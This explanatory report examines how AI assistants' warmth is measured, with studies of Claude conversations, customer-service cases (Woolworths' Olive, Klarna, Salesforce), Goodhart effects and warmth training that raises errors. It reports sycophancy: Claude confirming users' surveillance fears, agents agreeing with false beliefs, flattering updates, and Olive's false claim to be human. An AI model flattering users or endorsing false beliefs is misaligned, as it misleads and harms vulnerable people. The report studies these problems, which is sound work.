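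The researchers also ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". The selection method partly explains this lower share, because the classifier used expressions of regret to find these cases.

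Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs up than average. They had no reason to complain because they didn't know anything was wrong, so user ratings can't be relied on to reveal this kind of harm.

The comparison has three weaknesses: few users rate conversations, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues did compare different replies, and people also rated the flattering ones higher. The two kinds of evidence together are more convincing than either alone.

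Most of the distorted beliefs arose when Claude agreed with users' claims rather than making up its own. In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". These stories often grew over dozens of messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop slowly.

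The potential for distortion also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all traffic would hide most of that difference. Similarly, if most customers only want their balance, the bank's agent could look safe overall even though it often takes sides in disputes.

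### Customer-service cases

There is much less public evidence from customer service. Companies rarely explain why they changed an agent's manner, and news reports often mix up cold or inappropriate replies with wrong answers. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 provide close to the information an operator would want, but only one documents a specific failure of tone.

Olive is the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. RNZ (2026) reported in February that when a customer gave Olive a date of birth over the phone, it began to ramble about its mother, saying she was born in the same year. Another customer complained of "fake banter" and fake typing sounds. According to The Star's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), another person wrote that Olive kept telling their mother it was a real person.

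Woolworths said a staff member had written Olive's responses about birthdays several years earlier to help it connect with customers more personally. The company removed the responses after customer feedback, according to The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue*. Woolworths also said that feedback on Olive had been very positive since 2018 and that many customers mentioned its personality, Mediaweek reported in *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*.

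The story about the mother was a failure of tone and fit, because the customer wanted help and got small talk about a parent the machine doesn't have. A claim to be human is also false. By the company's account, a person wrote the lines and meant them to be friendly, so the mistake wasn't a language model's. Some customers evidently found the lines creepy even though overall feedback was good. But the company doesn't say in its explanation whether reviewers had ever heard the lines in a real call, so the case isn't evidence against any particular kind of review.

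Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course more visibly but gave less specific reasons. It had announced that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. TechRadar reported the company's claims that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. But in May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions, resulting in "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began recruiting freelance staff and promised customers that they could always speak to a person. Its spokesperson, speaking to CX Dive, credited AI with speed and human staff with empathy.

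That slogan is the only direct link to empathy. Siemiatkowski's "lower quality" could refer to cold replies, wrong answers or problems the assistant couldn't solve. The earlier satisfaction score could have been accurate if the assistant mostly passed difficult cases to staff. The case is a reasonable warning against relying on a satisfaction score, but it doesn't document a failure of tone.

Salesforce changed the manner of the help agent on its own support site without publishing the failures behind the change. The company distinguishes "giving the wrong answers" from "striking the wrong tone" and admits that its agents occasionally do both. It designed the agent not to start troubleshooting immediately when a customer reports an outage. VentureBeat calls teaching the agent to say sorry "the real win" and reports that, after more than a million conversations, it resolves 84% of queries.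 That figure doesn't measure tone, because an agent can resolve a query coldly. These accounts include no figures for how often the tone was wrong before or after the change, and Salesforce has a commercial interest in the agent because it sells the product.

### When a score becomes a target

An operator that measures its agent's warmth will be tempted to train the agent to score higher. That training tends to make the score a less reliable measure of warmth, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

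Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose the bank's agent drafts 32 replies to every message and sends the one that the judge scores highest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen draft will on average score about 2.1 standard deviations above a typical one. But if the judge's scores correlate with clinicians' scores at 0.5, roughly the highest correlation that Badawi and colleagues found for empathy, clinicians would on average score the chosen draft only about 1.0 standard deviation above a typical one, so the replies would improve about half as much as the judge's scores suggest.

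The harm is greater if the judge also rewards bad replies. A judge that scores endorsement as warmth would pick "They clearly did this to punish you" whenever it was among the 32 drafts, even if the agent rarely wrote replies like it.

Making a model warmer can also damage qualities that the warmth score doesn't measure. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 AI responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o. People confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then tested all five on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

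The warmer models made more mistakes on all four subjects. On average, the training added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate, and the increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
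| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four subjects are between 5 and 9 points, so the larger figures must come from particular models or conditions.

The last row describes an everyday situation for customer-service agents. The bereaved customer might write, "I'm heartbroken about my dad. The card will get here before I fly, won't it?" The correct answer is no, but an agent trained for warmth may be more inclined to say yes, and a judge that scores only the reply's warmth would not penalize the error.

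Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warmer models gave shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so training alone did not explain the increase. Two of the three cold models performed about as well as the originals, so the experiment supports avoiding excessive warmth but doesn't give a good reason to make an agent cold.

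Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics missed the damage almost completely. Only the smallest of the five models scored lower, on one test of general knowledge, and all five still refused harmful requests about as often as before. OpenAI's offline tests were also falsely reassuring in April 2025. In both cases, the tests rarely required the model to disappoint anyone.

Most operators adjust an agent's instructions instead of training a model. When the researchers told three models to be warmer, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had after training, but two of the models still lost 12 to 14 points when users expressed a mistaken belief. An operator that adds "be warm and empathetic" to its agent's instructions should therefore recheck the agent's factual accuracy as well as its tone.

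The experiment is a limited guide to current products. Its models are old by late-2026 standards, and large developers use more elaborate training that might avoid the problem. The questions had known answers, and messages that combine grief with a factual mistake may be uncommon. The models also learned by imitating warm text rather than by maximising a score, so the experiment tests what happens when developers pursue one quality without protecting another, and doesn't directly test Goodhart's law.

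Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this and found a milder result. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a model into distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. A preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer, then picked the best. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Giving it more responses to pick from hardly changed how often it chose a harmful one. The researchers found their automated grader noisy, which could have hidden a small effect.

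Anthropic's preference model didn't favor such responses, as users apparently did, but it didn't penalize them either. This fits OpenAI's explanation of its own failure, in which a broader reward signal had limited flattery until the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened its influence. A target that includes honesty seems safer than one based only on approval, though two companies' accounts of their own systems are weak evidence.

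### Which problems become public

The flattery in the ChatGPT update became public because a familiar product changed abruptly for millions of people. Constant flattery attracts less attention. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the research by Cheng and colleagues also found that AI models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the view of someone asking for advice. No company had to withdraw a product over this, because users had no better version to compare it with.

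Slow changes are also easy to miss. The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic found the increase only by looking back over a year of data, and it can't tell whether the model, its users or the kind of people who give feedback changed.

Companies decide what outsiders learn. OpenAI described its testers' unease only in its second account, when the update was already in the news, and published no figures from the user trial. Anthropic published an unflattering study of its own product without pressure from a scandal, but readers can't check the conversations. Anthropic points out that outside researchers must either rely on analyses that answer the company's questions or use public collections of conversations that may not represent ordinary use. It has let three outside institutions run their own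 studies of Claude's traffic, which should help if they are free to publish what they find.

Even a well-documented incident does not show how often a problem occurs. Customers' posts about Olive's mother prove that the problem existed, but calculating its rate would require the number of calls in which Olive used those lines and the total number of calls. A company with two public incidents does not necessarily have a worse agent than a company with none, because it may have more customers or be more candid.

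Public complaints also misrepresent which problems are common. Suppose the bank's agent is rude to 100 customers in a month and wrongly agrees with 1,000 others about who is to blame for their troubles. If 5% of the first group complain but only 0.1% of the second do, the bank receives five complaints about rudeness and one about false agreement. Rudeness would then seem five times as common as false agreement, when it is a tenth as common.
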